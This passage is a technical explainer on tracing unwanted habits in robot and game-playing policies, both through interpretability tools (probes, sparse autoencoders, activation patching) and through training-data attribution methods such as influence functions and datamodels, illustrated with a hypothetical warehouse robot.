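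Researchers took policies trained on the original versions of 17 games and tested them on about 30 variations of those games. Other developers had already published most of the policies. Every type of policy did significantly worse overall on the variations. One type, IMPALA, still averaged better than human experts on the changed games, but it lost more than half of its original performance on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers chose for a comparison with people.

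For that comparison, about 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both it and one variation. On average, people did better on the variation than on the original in 13 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze.

The readable policies lost less performance than most, about 20% overall. Colour changes hardly affected policies that received a list of objects instead of an image. But these policies still often failed when the researchers changed how a game worked, so giving a policy the right objects does not ensure that it learns the right relations between them.

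Blüml and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning consistently produces shortcuts. Their results show that the policies adapt badly, but are weaker evidence of shortcuts. For the comparison with people, the researchers chose variations on which most policies did worse and people were likely to cope, so the 15 games can't show how common such failures are. A policy could also fail in Freeway because it had never seen a stationary car, even if it used the right cues in ordinary traffic. To establish a shortcut in that game, researchers would need to identify a cue, break its link with the correct action and then train a policy that can't use it, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Pong.

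## Can reading a policy's internal activity explain a quirk?

Delfosse and colleagues' Pong policy chose its moves with a decision tree, so they could read the comparisons that made it follow the wrong paddle. A neural network has no such list to read, but researchers can record its activations, the numbers its units produce while it turns an observation into an action, and search them for the computation behind a quirk. Some tools only show what the network responds to. With the strongest ones, researchers change an activation and check whether the behaviour changes too.

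### Saliency maps and probes

The kind of importance map that looked sensible in the Pong study is also called a saliency map. For a steering output a and a pixel xᵢ, the simplest version uses |∂a/∂xᵢ|, the size of the derivative, to measure how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. A map for the warehouse robot might highlight the stripe of sunlight just before a veer. That would be consistent with the stripe causing the veer, but also with the robot using the stripe to locate the doorway and veering for some other reason.

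By 2020, researchers often used saliency maps to explain what game-playing policies were doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen altered Atari games to test explanations that the maps had suggested, and the results often failed to support them. Saliency maps can suggest what to test, but researchers still need to run the experiment.

A linear probe tests whether one layer of a network contains a particular piece of information. Researchers record the layer's activations x over many runs, along with some fact about each moment, such as the gripper's height. They then fit weights W and a constant b so that Wᵀx + b predicts the height as closely as possible. If the prediction also works on new runs, the layer contains information about the height. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues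 fitted probes to four robot models and found that the robot's current state was generally easier to read than its next action.

A policy may contain information that it doesn't use. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave robot models several types of instruction, including correct, empty and negated ones. A probe could tell the types apart with more than 99% accuracy. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Likewise, a probe that could detect sunlight from the warehouse robot's internal activity would show only that the network registers sunlight, not that this affects what the robot does.

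### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can turn up patterns that nobody had in mind. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the policy's activations as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Each uᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and αᵢ is how active that feature is at the moment. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + … + αₘ), where x̂ is the sum on the right. The squared term keeps x̂ close to x, and the other term pushes most of the αᵢ to zero. Some versions instead limit how many features can be active at once. The method assumes that networks represent more quantities than they have units, so a single unit helps represent several and is hard to interpret by itself.

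Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active. If those moments all show a gripper closing, they call it a gripper-closing feature. Ahmed and colleagues use a stricter rule. They fix the list of possible names in advance and keep a name only if it is correct at least 90% of the time when the feature is active in new runs. When they applied this rule to an untrained copy of the robot model OpenVLA, none of its features got a name. This is reassuring because Méloux and colleagues collected reports of sensible-looking explanations for random networks.

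Even a reliable name for a feature describes only an association. To learn whether the policy acts on the feature, researchers have to change it while the policy runs. They can set it to zero, hold it at a high value or overwrite the activations with a recording from another run. They can then use an explanation to make a prediction that could prove wrong, which was missing from the explanations based on saliency maps.

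Probes can also guide interventions. The smallest change to the policy's internal activity that moves a linear probe's height reading from h to h* is (h* − h)W/‖W‖², where W is the probe's weight vector. If the arm rises after this change, the policy uses that direction, but if only the reading changes, the probe has found information that the policy doesn't use.

### Changing features in robot arms

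In an early steering study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) chose groups of neurons linked to words such as "fast" and "slow" and held them at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons fixed than with the "slow" ones, over ten tasks with ten rollouts each per setting.

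The researchers also tested π0-FAST on a real arm, with ten rollouts per variant. The "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts, but the "high" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the "slow" neurons had an effect and the "fast" neurons had almost none. But the robot carried out only the unaltered policy's movements in that test, while the researchers recorded what the altered versions would have done, so it can't show what would have happened once the arm had acted on the changes.

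Sparse features allow more specific changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found a feature in π0.5 that is active when the gripper is lined up above an object. When they added it to the policy's activity throughout a run, the arm approached the object and hovered without picking it up. Adding a feature associated with carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and it once pushed a basket out of the way. They tried each change on three simulated tasks.

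A developer who saw an arm hover like this with no intervention would call it a quirk. The experiment shows that too much of this feature can cause hovering, but not that this feature is the cause when an arm hovers unprompted. To show that, somebody would have to remove the feature from such an arm and see whether it started grasping again.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, removed features to study ordinary success rather than a quirk. They ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at key moments in a movement, then switched off the top ones one at a time. In OpenVLA, this cut the average success rate from 68% to 49%, while switching off random features made almost no difference.

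π0.5 has a part that processes images and instructions, called the backbone, and a part that generates movements, called the action expert. Switching off single features in the backbone lowered success by less than three percentage points. In the action expert, the same procedure brought success close to zero at most layers, whichever of three ranking methods had picked the features. This is a trap for anyone diagnosing a quirk. A robot that can barely move doesn't veer either, so the quirk would vanish even if the feature had nothing to do with it.

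Smaller changes to a feature can be more informative than large ones. In each of two tasks, Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-expert feature by 1.5. The arm lifted a bowl six or seven centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 50 trials. One of the two features came from a random sample, so a clean effect on movement doesn't show that the ranking method found anything special.

### Do these models replay memorised movements?

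Swann and colleagues sorted features into general ones, which are active across many scenes, and memorised ones, which are tied to particular recordings. They classified 97% of π0.5's features as memorised when the model was trained on LIBERO, and 89% when it was trained on DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot recordings. For OpenVLA the share was 99.6%. Memorised features are an obvious place to look for the cause of habits such as returning to an old task's location. When the researchers amplified some of these features, the arm sometimes drifted in one direction and sometimes seemed to replay a memorised movement.

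The percentages depend on many choices. A simple classifier sorted the features using statistics such as how often each one switches on and in how many recordings. For each set of training recordings, the researchers trained the classifier on 30 features they had labelled by hand. The OpenVLA figure comes from the classifier fitted to π0.5's LIBERO features. Swann and colleagues recommend comparing the percentages between models rather than relying on their absolute values. The lower percentage for DROID fits the idea that varied data reduces memorisation.

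Ahmed and colleagues dispute Swann's finding that almost everything in these models is memorised. Swann's group had averaged the activations for all parts of the image, instruction and action into one vector before looking for features. Ahmed's group kept them separate and found many features whose labels still fit in new runs, including some on a task left out of the analysis. This casts doubt on Swann's finding, but it doesn't show that most features are general.

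Grant and colleagues also found evidence against averaging. When they replaced π0.5's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the policy succeeded in 81% of runs if the autoencoder had treated each part separately, and in 3% if it had averaged the parts.

Their main experiment appears at first to support memorisation. They recorded π0.5's activity during one task and wrote it into the network while the policy was running a different task in another scene. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect varied across six policies and more than 420,000 rollouts, with rates of 57% for GR00T N1.5 and 52% for SmolVLA. On a real arm running π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task in 44 of 52 runs, compared with one of 48 when the researchers wrote in random activity of the same strength. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still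 went to the recorded position in all 50 runs.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's movements are tied to fixed positions in the workspace. But they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every step, which is close to replaying the recorded movements. The random control shows that the content of the recording matters, but doesn't rule this out. Without the overwriting, the real arm went to where the object now was. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the last layers contain than of what normally determines where the arm goes.

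### Looking ahead in chess, misjudging rings in Go

The most detailed account of a mechanism in a game program explains a skill rather than a quirk. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network looks ahead to future moves even without tree search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it unusually easy to study.

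Researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity on one board position into its run on another. They took a puzzle that the network solves and changed one detail of the board so that the original solution no longer worked. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered version. If the network lost confidence in the right move, the activations for that square had been carrying information it needed.

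The square where the player would land a piece on the following turn was unusually important. Patching it at one layer reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced them by an average of 0.55, excluding squares directly involved in the immediate move or the alteration. A single connection carries information from that landing square to the square of the immediate move. Setting its strength to zero, one number out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had settled on one line of play.

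This is strong evidence because a probe and several kinds of intervention gave consistent results. Jenner and colleagues couldn't say for certain why the opponent's reply in between mattered less, or why the network stores information mainly on the square a piece moves to rather than the one it leaves.

They also chose their 22,500 puzzles from positions that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. They left out the network's failures because they wouldn't have known which wrong line of play to look for. Somebody diagnosing a quirk usually has to start from those failures. The study also doesn't explain why Leela is slow to finish won endgames.

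Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups. They compared its activations in pairs of nearly identical positions, where a small change completed or broke the ring. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone left the board situation mostly the same but dramatically changed the evaluation by many versions of the network. As a control, they made a similar change where the ring was already broken. They also compared versions from before and after ring positions were added to the training data.

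Comparing such pairs can show at which layer the network begins to process a complete ring differently, but not what rule it applies there or whether that difference causes the wrong evaluation. Patching activations from the broken ring into the complete one would test the causal link. To test Wu's suggestion that the network misapplies rules of thumb about eyes, researchers would also need to find activity that represents an eye and change it.

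### Testing a feature in the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse company trains a sparse autoencoder on its policy and finds a feature that responds to bright edges on the floor. To show that this feature causes the veer, the developers would first need to record enough veers. At a rate of 4%, 2,000 approaches would give about 80. They could use half to choose the feature and the other half to test it, because some of the thousands of features will match 40 veers by chance.

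The developers should measure the feature just before each veer begins, because the veer itself will cause many of the later changes. They should also measure it in approaches that went wrong in other ways. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly compares successes, one particular kind of failure and other failures. Without this comparison, the developers might pick a feature that is active whenever an approach is going wrong.

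With a simulator that can replay the 40 test approaches exactly, including the policy's random numbers, they could then test the interventions by running each approach under four conditions. The results here are invented.

| Stripe of sunlight | Bright-edge feature | Veers in 40 replays |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Left alone | 40 |
| Painted out | Left alone | 2 |
| Present | Switched off | 10 |
| Painted out | Held at its recorded values | 28 |

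Painting out the stripe prevents 38 veers, so sunlight is the trigger in nearly all these cases. Switching off the feature prevents 30, and restoring its activity without sunlight brings most of the veers back. These results would be good evidence that sunlight causes the veer largely through this feature. But at least eight of the veers prevented by painting out the stripe still happen when the feature is switched off, so the stripe must also affect the steering in some other way.

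The developers would still need several controls. Switching off other features that are equally active should leave nearly all the veers in place. With the bright-edge feature off, the robot should still get through doorways normally. Otherwise, the veers could have stopped because of a general collapse like the one Jin and colleagues saw in π0.5. Turning the feature up within its usual range should push the robot to the left.

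A developer who knows only a feature's name can't be sure which way a robot will move when that feature is turned up. Ahmed and colleagues held individual features at high values in OpenVLA, and for 12 of 14 kinds of motion the arm moved as the feature's name predicted in at least 92% of steps. In π0.5, the arm reliably moved the opposite way. Turning up a feature that is normally active when the arm is about to move in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The researchers attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

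On a real robot, the developers would have to compare how often it veers with the feature switched off and with it left alone. They would need roughly 425 approaches in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 4% to 1%. Testing only in sunlight would reduce that number, because the robot would veer more often.

### What a mechanism leaves out

These tests, like changes to the scene, examine only the finished policy, so even if every test succeeded, the company still wouldn't know about the pallet in the training recordings. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tries to solve this problem by linking features to the training episodes that shaped a behaviour.

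The same work treats a feature as a small group of directions rather than a single one, so even the definition of a feature is the researcher's choice. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses Swann and colleagues' measures but divides general features into those that reflect the present situation and those that predict what comes next. The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on OpenVLA from different random starts, the two shared 81 to 83% of their named features. A bright-edge feature that appears in only one of several autoencoders is less trustworthy than one that appears in all of them.

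An autoencoder can also reproduce nearly all of a policy's activity and still lose information the policy needs. Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders on OpenVLA that captured at least 91% of the variation in its activity at each of four layers. But when the reconstructed activity replaced the original, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to almost zero at three of the layers, and to 35% at the other. OpenVLA chooses its movements from a fixed set of steps, so a slight error can make it choose the wrong one. The cause of a quirk could be in the small part of the activity that the autoencoder's features don't capture.

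Detecting failures from a policy's internal activity is easier than explaining them. Features labelled by Ahmed and colleagues flagged failures in π0.5 with few false alarms, but explanations based on such features identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Complete explanations have proved difficult in language models too. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities to favour safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

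A partial account of a policy's internal activity can be enough to diagnose a quirk, provided that developers check whether something else in the policy can cause the same behaviour. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature made no difference in 28% of the concept and task combinations they tried in SmolVLA, and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. They think several features often carry the same concept. If so, a developer who switches off the bright-edge feature and still sees the robot veer can't conclude that the feature is irrelevant, because another feature may have caused the veer. Switching off both together would test that.

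## Can a quirk be traced to the training data behind it?

To find the pallet that caused the warehouse robot's veer, the company's developers would have to search the training recordings. They could delete one recording, train a new policy, count the veers and repeat this for every other recording, but 10,000 recordings would require 10,000 training runs. Data attribution uses less computation to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

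Many attribution methods build on the influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

### The influence function

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average error L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ), where n is the number of examples and ℓ(zᵢ; θ) is the error on example zᵢ. The derivation has three steps:

1. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε·ℓ(z; θ).
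2. Work out how far the policy's weights move. At the old minimum, the slope of L is zero. Moving the weights by Δθ changes that slope to about H·Δθ, where H is the curvature of L. At the new minimum the slopes must cancel, so H·Δθ + ε·∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0, which gives Δθ = −ε·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ).
3. Choose a number f that measures the behaviour, such as the steering angle at a particular doorway. It changes by about ∇f(θ)·Δθ.

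Dividing that change by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(f, z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The last factor, ∇ℓ(z; θ), is the direction in which the error on this example rises fastest. Training pushes the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H⁻¹ converts that push into a movement of the weights, which is smaller in directions where L curves steeply, and ∇f(θ) converts the movement into a change in behaviour. Each example normally has a weight of 1/n, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n, and the predicted change in f is −I/n.

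Suppose the warehouse policy has only one weight θ, the angle at which it steers left at a sunny doorway. The driver went straight in four of five recordings and swung 10 degrees left around the pallet in the fifth. If the error for a recorded angle a is ½(θ − a)², training sets θ to the average of the recordings, which is 2 degrees. For the swerve, ∇ℓ is 2 − 10 = −8. The curvature is 1, and ∇f is also 1 because the behaviour of interest is θ itself. The influence is therefore 8, and removing the swerve should change the angle by −8/5, or −1.6 degrees. For each straight recording, ∇ℓ is 2, and removing one should change the angle by +0.4 degrees.

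Retraining without the swerve would change the angle by −2 degrees, to 0. The estimate is too small because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight, and one recording in five is a large share. With one swerve among 100 recordings, the estimate would be −0.099 degrees and the true change −0.1. Adding up estimates for several recordings is riskier. If two of the five recordings showed the swerve, their estimates would add up to −2.4 degrees, but removing both would change the angle by −4 degrees.

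H is a table with a row and a column for every weight in the network. For π0.5, which has 4.1 billion weights, it would have about 17 billion billion entries, so nobody calculates it directly. Researchers usually compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection and approximate the curvature from the compressed gradients. The derivation also assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is only roughly true for large networks.

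### Scoring whole robot runs

A veer consists of many actions. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore extended influence functions from single predictions to whole rollouts.

They begin with the influence of one moment in a demonstration on one action that the trained policy took. Here f is log π(a′ | s′), the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to action a′ in situation s′. Adding up these action influences over a rollout shows how strongly a demonstration encouraged what the robot did, but not whether the result was good. The researchers therefore multiply the total by the rollout's outcome R, which is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration's influence on performance is then the average over rollouts of

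(R / T) × (sum of its action influences on that rollout),

where T is the number of steps in a run. Suppose a demonstration's action influences, after dividing by T, come to 2 for each of three failed rollouts and 1 for a successful one. Its score is (−2 − 2 − 2 + 1)/4 = −1.25, so the policy would probably do better without it.

This calculation needs no model of how books, bins or floors behave. The expected outcome is found by multiplying each possible rollout's R by its probability and adding up the results. The logarithm of that probability splits into terms for the policy's actions and terms for the surroundings' responses. Only the action terms depend on the policy's weights, so the others disappear when researchers take the derivative with respect to those weights.

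The researchers calculated a looser approximation for their robot because it used Diffusion Policy, which does not supply action probabilities directly. When they substituted the training error, the highest-scoring demonstrations rarely resembled what the robot was doing. They switched to the squared size of the network's output, which had better predicted the effect of removing data in earlier work on other diffusion models. The resulting scores do not measure exactly what the formula describes, so experiments have to show whether they are useful.

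### The bookshelf and the bin

In one experiment, a robot arm had to pull a particular book from a shelf. The arm could pull the book out horizontally if it stood alone, but had to use a vertical movement if another book lay on top, to keep that book from falling.

Agia and colleagues planted a shortcut in the 120 demonstrations. Sixty showed the book alone and 20 showed a stacked book, all against a white background. The other 40 showed a stacked book against a dark background. Both movements were equally common overall, but three-quarters of the white-background demonstrations used the horizontal pull.

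The policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 44% of rollouts, all in front of a white background. It often pulled horizontally even with a book on top. The researchers scored the demonstrations using 25 real-robot rollouts, removed half of them and trained a new policy, which succeeded in 84% of rollouts. The filtering mainly reduced the number of horizontal pulls in front of a white background.

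A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell states in successful rollouts from states in failed ones, then removes demonstrations that resemble the failures. It appeared to identify the cause of failure as the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed. But the failures came partly from the surplus of horizontal pulls, and the demonstrations with a stacked book were the only ones that showed the correct vertical pull. Removing those demonstrations would strengthen the shortcut.

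An improvement from 11 successes in 25 to 21 in 25 is unlikely to be luck in the rollouts. Two other filtering methods hardly helped, so having less data doesn't explain it. However, the researchers averaged over three seeds in simulation but not on the real arm, so part of the real arm's gain could come from a luckier training run. They also kept the background white in every test. Testing with a dark background would have shown more directly that the white one triggered the wrong pull.

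The bin task tests the method on an unwanted behaviour that happens every time. The arm had to move a recycling bin under a receptacle. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin, and in 40 it picked the bin up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The camera could not show this change. The original policy always slid the bin and failed in every rollout.

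Demo-SCORE could not be used here because it needs successes to compare with the failures. With Agia and colleagues' method, R was −1 for every rollout, so the demonstrations that most encouraged sliding scored lowest. Policies trained on the data this method chose succeeded in 84 to 88% of rollouts. Two methods that favour smooth, predictable demonstrations kept too many slides, and the policies trained on their selections still failed. A developer who looked for clumsy recordings would also have kept too many slides.

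### Replacing "success" with "shows the quirk"

The derivation works for any outcome that a developer can record for each rollout. The warehouse robot's developers could set R to 1 if the robot veered and 0 if it didn't. The expected outcome is then the veer rate, and a recording's score estimates how much that rate would rise if the recording were given extra weight. Agia and colleagues found that their method also worked when they scored failures as 0, though they warn that this may require more rollouts. They did not test the method on a habit such as veering.

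The main practical problem is that the veer is rare. In two of the simulated tasks, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 rollouts, and in the hardest task after 50 to 100. At a veer rate of 4%, collecting 25 veers would take about 625 ordinary approaches. Testing at sunny doorways would reduce that number if sunlight is the trigger.

The developers could also reduce the noise by subtracting the average veer rate from R. A veer would then count as 0.96 and an ordinary approach as −0.04. This leaves the expected scores unchanged, because no recording can make every possible rollout more likely. They should also leave out actions taken after the veer starts, since those can't affect whether it happened.

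*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes another way to target a specific behaviour. Researchers found a feature inside π0.5 that is active when the arm recovers from a failed grasp. They removed the parts of the DROID recordings where this feature stayed above a threshold, then retrained the policy. They measured recovery in 15 trials in which they disturbed the arm, and ordinary performance in 20 others. They report that the filtering changed recovery while preserving overall performance. For comparison, they also selected the same number of frames at random, by similarity and by TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method.

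This approach finds recordings that activate the same feature as the behaviour. It would find the swerves around the pallet if they activated the same feature as the robot's veer, but it could miss a recording that contributed to the veer in a less obvious way.

### Datamodels

A datamodel takes a list of training examples and predicts how a policy trained on them would behave. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) uses an additive datamodel, which gives each example zᵢ a score τ(zᵢ) and sums the scores of the examples in the training set to make its prediction.

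The most direct way to find the scores is to train many policies on random subsets of the data, measure how each one behaves and fit the scores by linear regression. Suppose warehouse policies trained with the pallet week veer in 4% of approaches, and otherwise similar policies trained without it veer in 1%. The regression would attribute about three percentage points to that week. Unlike an influence function, this method involves actual retraining, so the developers don't have to estimate curvature or assume that training reached a minimum.

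The regression takes an amount of computation that is hard to justify for large models, because each of its data points is a trained policy. Dass and colleagues therefore also differentiate through the steps of training to calculate how the final policy would respond to a small change in each example's weight. These derivatives, called metagradients, take much less computation than training many policies, but, like influence functions, they extrapolate from small changes.

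They also avoid robot rollouts by measuring how well a policy predicts the actions in a small set of demonstrations held back from training. In one simulated task, policies trained on data selected this way were almost as successful as those trained on data selected using real success rates. Using metagradients instead of regression reduced success slightly further. A developer investigating a veer could instead hold back the first moments of recorded veers and find which training data make the policy more likely to reproduce them. This would measure the policy's tendency to veer in those situations, but not how often it gets into them.

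Scores for single examples are noisy because each example has a small effect. Dass and colleagues therefore group neighbouring moments, or whole tasks, and score each group. The warehouse developers could score whole weeks of recordings, which would be less precise but might still lead them to the pallet.

An additive datamodel can still mislead. Suppose two weeks of training data each contain enough swerves to cause the quirk. Removing either week alone changes little, but removing both eliminates the quirk. The datamodel adds one fixed score per week, so it can't predict all of these results exactly.

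### Larger models and redundant recordings

Agia and colleagues found that their influence calculation took about as much computation as training for policies with about 24 million weights. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the calculation to vision-language-action models with billions of weights. In a network layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two much smaller lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the error signals passed back to it. *ATHENA* compresses those lists separately instead of building the full gradient, and keeps only the main directions of variation when approximating the curvature. For data covering 50 simulated tasks, these changes cut the calculation from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

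On six real-robot tasks, a model trained on the two-thirds of demonstrations selected using the scores succeeded in 68% of 150 runs. A model trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 60%, a difference that chance could explain. A model trained on a random two-thirds succeeded in 50%. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between 68% and 50%, so the scores probably contain useful information.

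Ranking demonstrations by a single total score can select many redundant ones and miss complementary ones. Suppose one demonstration has an influence of 3 on the first of two rollouts and none on the second, while another has the reverse. If both rollouts succeed, the two demonstrations get the same total even though they support different behaviour. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping each demonstration's influence on each rollout separate and choosing demonstrations that are both useful and different from those already selected.

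Such profiles could help diagnose a quirk. If one set of recordings makes the warehouse robot more likely to veer at the north doorway and another makes it more likely to veer at the south doorway, the quirk may have two origins, which a single score for each recording would not show.

| Method | Main cost | How well the selected data worked |
|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues | 25 real rollouts per task; calculation costs about as much as training | Bookshelf success rose from 44% to 84% |
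| Dass and colleagues, regression | Many trained policies | Slightly better than metagradients in a simulated task |
| Dass and colleagues, metagradients | Differentiating through training; no rollouts | About as good as regression, at much lower cost |
| Xu and colleagues | 25.7 GPU-hours for 50 simulated tasks, plus rollouts | 68% success on real tasks, against 60% with all the data |
| Zhu and colleagues | Influence calculation, plus choosing a varied subset | 35 to 80 percentage points better than using all the simulated data on three real tasks |

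All these results measure whether the chosen data produced better policies. A method can choose data well and still be wrong about individual recordings, since it can discard a mostly harmful third of the data without scoring every recording correctly. Diagnosis requires more accurate scores, especially if a developer wants to identify one recording as the cause.

### Why is reinforcement learning harder?

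Removing one recording in imitation learning leaves the others unchanged, but in reinforcement learning the policy collects its own data, so removing one early experience would also change the later ones. A developer can't calculate this effect from the data that the original policy collected alone.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by considering one round of training at a time. It studies PPO, a common algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience, called a buffer, and updating the policy on it. The buffer is fixed within each round, so the method estimates how much each record in it contributed to that round's update. A record gets a positive score if training on it moved the weights in a direction that increases the target, which can be the probability of a particular action or a measure of expected reward.

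In a driving-simulator study, a policy learned to choose "slower" when it was close behind another vehicle. At first, the records that most influenced this behaviour linked "slower" with good results, or other actions with bad results, regardless of the situation. Later, the most influential records came mainly from situations in which the car was close behind another one. As learning finished, the influence scores became mostly noise, so a developer who examined only the last buffer of records would learn little about why the car slows down. To investigate a habit in this way, a team needs saved policies and buffers from the period when the habit formed.

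The records that most impeded learning usually had bad estimates of whether an action was better or worse than average. Removing harmful records helped the policies match ordinary training in 20 to 67% fewer rounds. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies a similar filter to language models. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a developer can't tell from a high score what the finished policy would have done without that record.

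*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces a training record's influence through later rounds of training, separating its effect on later weight updates from its effect on what the policy experiences next. In a simulated Moon landing, some records that looked harmful in the short term helped in the long run.

They also checked their estimates against retraining on two simulated walking robots. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. Including the effect on future experience made almost no difference. However, this test covered only two rounds of training, and a quirk may develop over hundreds.

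Even these weak scores were useful for filtering. Across six simulated environments, removing the records with the worst scores reduced the number of rollouts needed to match ordinary training by an average of 42.8%. This does not show that the scores are accurate enough to identify the few experiences behind a particular quirk.

Exact answers are possible for much simpler policies. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a car in the CARLA simulator using a policy that stores the estimated value of each action in a table instead of a neural network. Because they logged every update, they could rebuild the table with any chosen experiences left out. They examined 47 decisions where the trained car chose a different action from a policy that soon failed. In 46 of them, removing a few bad experiences, or just their penalties, made the trained car choose the failing policy's action.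 A single experience was typically enough.

In one situation, for example, the car preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead. In episode 435, accelerating straight ahead had taken the car off the road, and without that experience it would have chosen to accelerate. When the researchers kept the experience but removed its penalty, the car still preferred to brake, but only slightly. Removing random experiences from elsewhere never changed a decision. But removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same situation changed 6 of the 26 decisions they could test, so bad experiences were not always the only explanation.

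This replay is exact only for the recorded log. If the car had not left the road in episode 435, it would have collected different data afterwards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that when a learner shapes its own data, replaying a log does not in general reveal the true effect of a sample. To find that effect, developers need further assumptions about how the learner's actions affect the data it collects.

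### A test with a known cause

The best way to test an attribution method is to apply it to a habit whose cause the researchers already know. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of such tests for reinforcement learning on a small language model. It tests the kind of gradient-based ranking that developers might use on robots, though it doesn't involve robots itself.

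Nautiyal first trained the model on ten examples that linked the nonsense prompt "frobnitz" to the nonsense word "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about half of the responses could earn a large bonus if they contained that word. The responses that earned it were the planted cause. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without such responses weakened the habit, but retraining without an equal number of random responses did not.

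Each attribution method then ranked the responses. The table shows what share of each method's n top-ranked responses were part of the planted cause, where n is the number of responses that had received the bonus.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the habit | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Most recent buffer only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
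| Random order | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |

The targeted methods did much better than random order, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the habit, beat the best of them on two of the three seeds. This is because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing if they all receive the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, which produced large gradients. The targeted methods had therefore mostly found the steps at which the model was learning anything. Among those steps, no method did much better than random order.

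Methods limited to the most recent buffer found nothing because they examined only the end of the training run, and the cause lay early in training.

Part of the problem was that Nautiyal had recorded one gradient per training step, so every response in a step got the same score. Separate gradients for newly generated responses allowed a finer comparison, but there was another confounder. By then the model nearly always used the planted word, so responses containing it also had the highest probability under the model. A simple measure of that probability identified the habit at least as well as the gradient methods.

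After Nautiyal corrected for this, the results varied between runs. On one seed, the targeted method distinguished responses with the habit from those without it, but with a fresh set of responses from the same trained model, its score was no longer clearly better than chance. Developers who ran the test once could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

One promising result was that, on all three seeds, the gradient for the planted word itself pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real responses containing the word. For a robot, the equivalent might be to score the few moments when a veer begins instead of the whole approach.

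Nautiyal tested one model with 1.5 billion weights and one training algorithm, so gradient size may matter less elsewhere. But developers could make a similar mistake with imitation learning. The influence formula includes the gradient of each training example, and an unusual recording can have a large gradient whatever behaviour a developer asks about. In the example with five recordings, the swerve's gradient was four times as large as that of a straight run.

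### Checking an attribution claim

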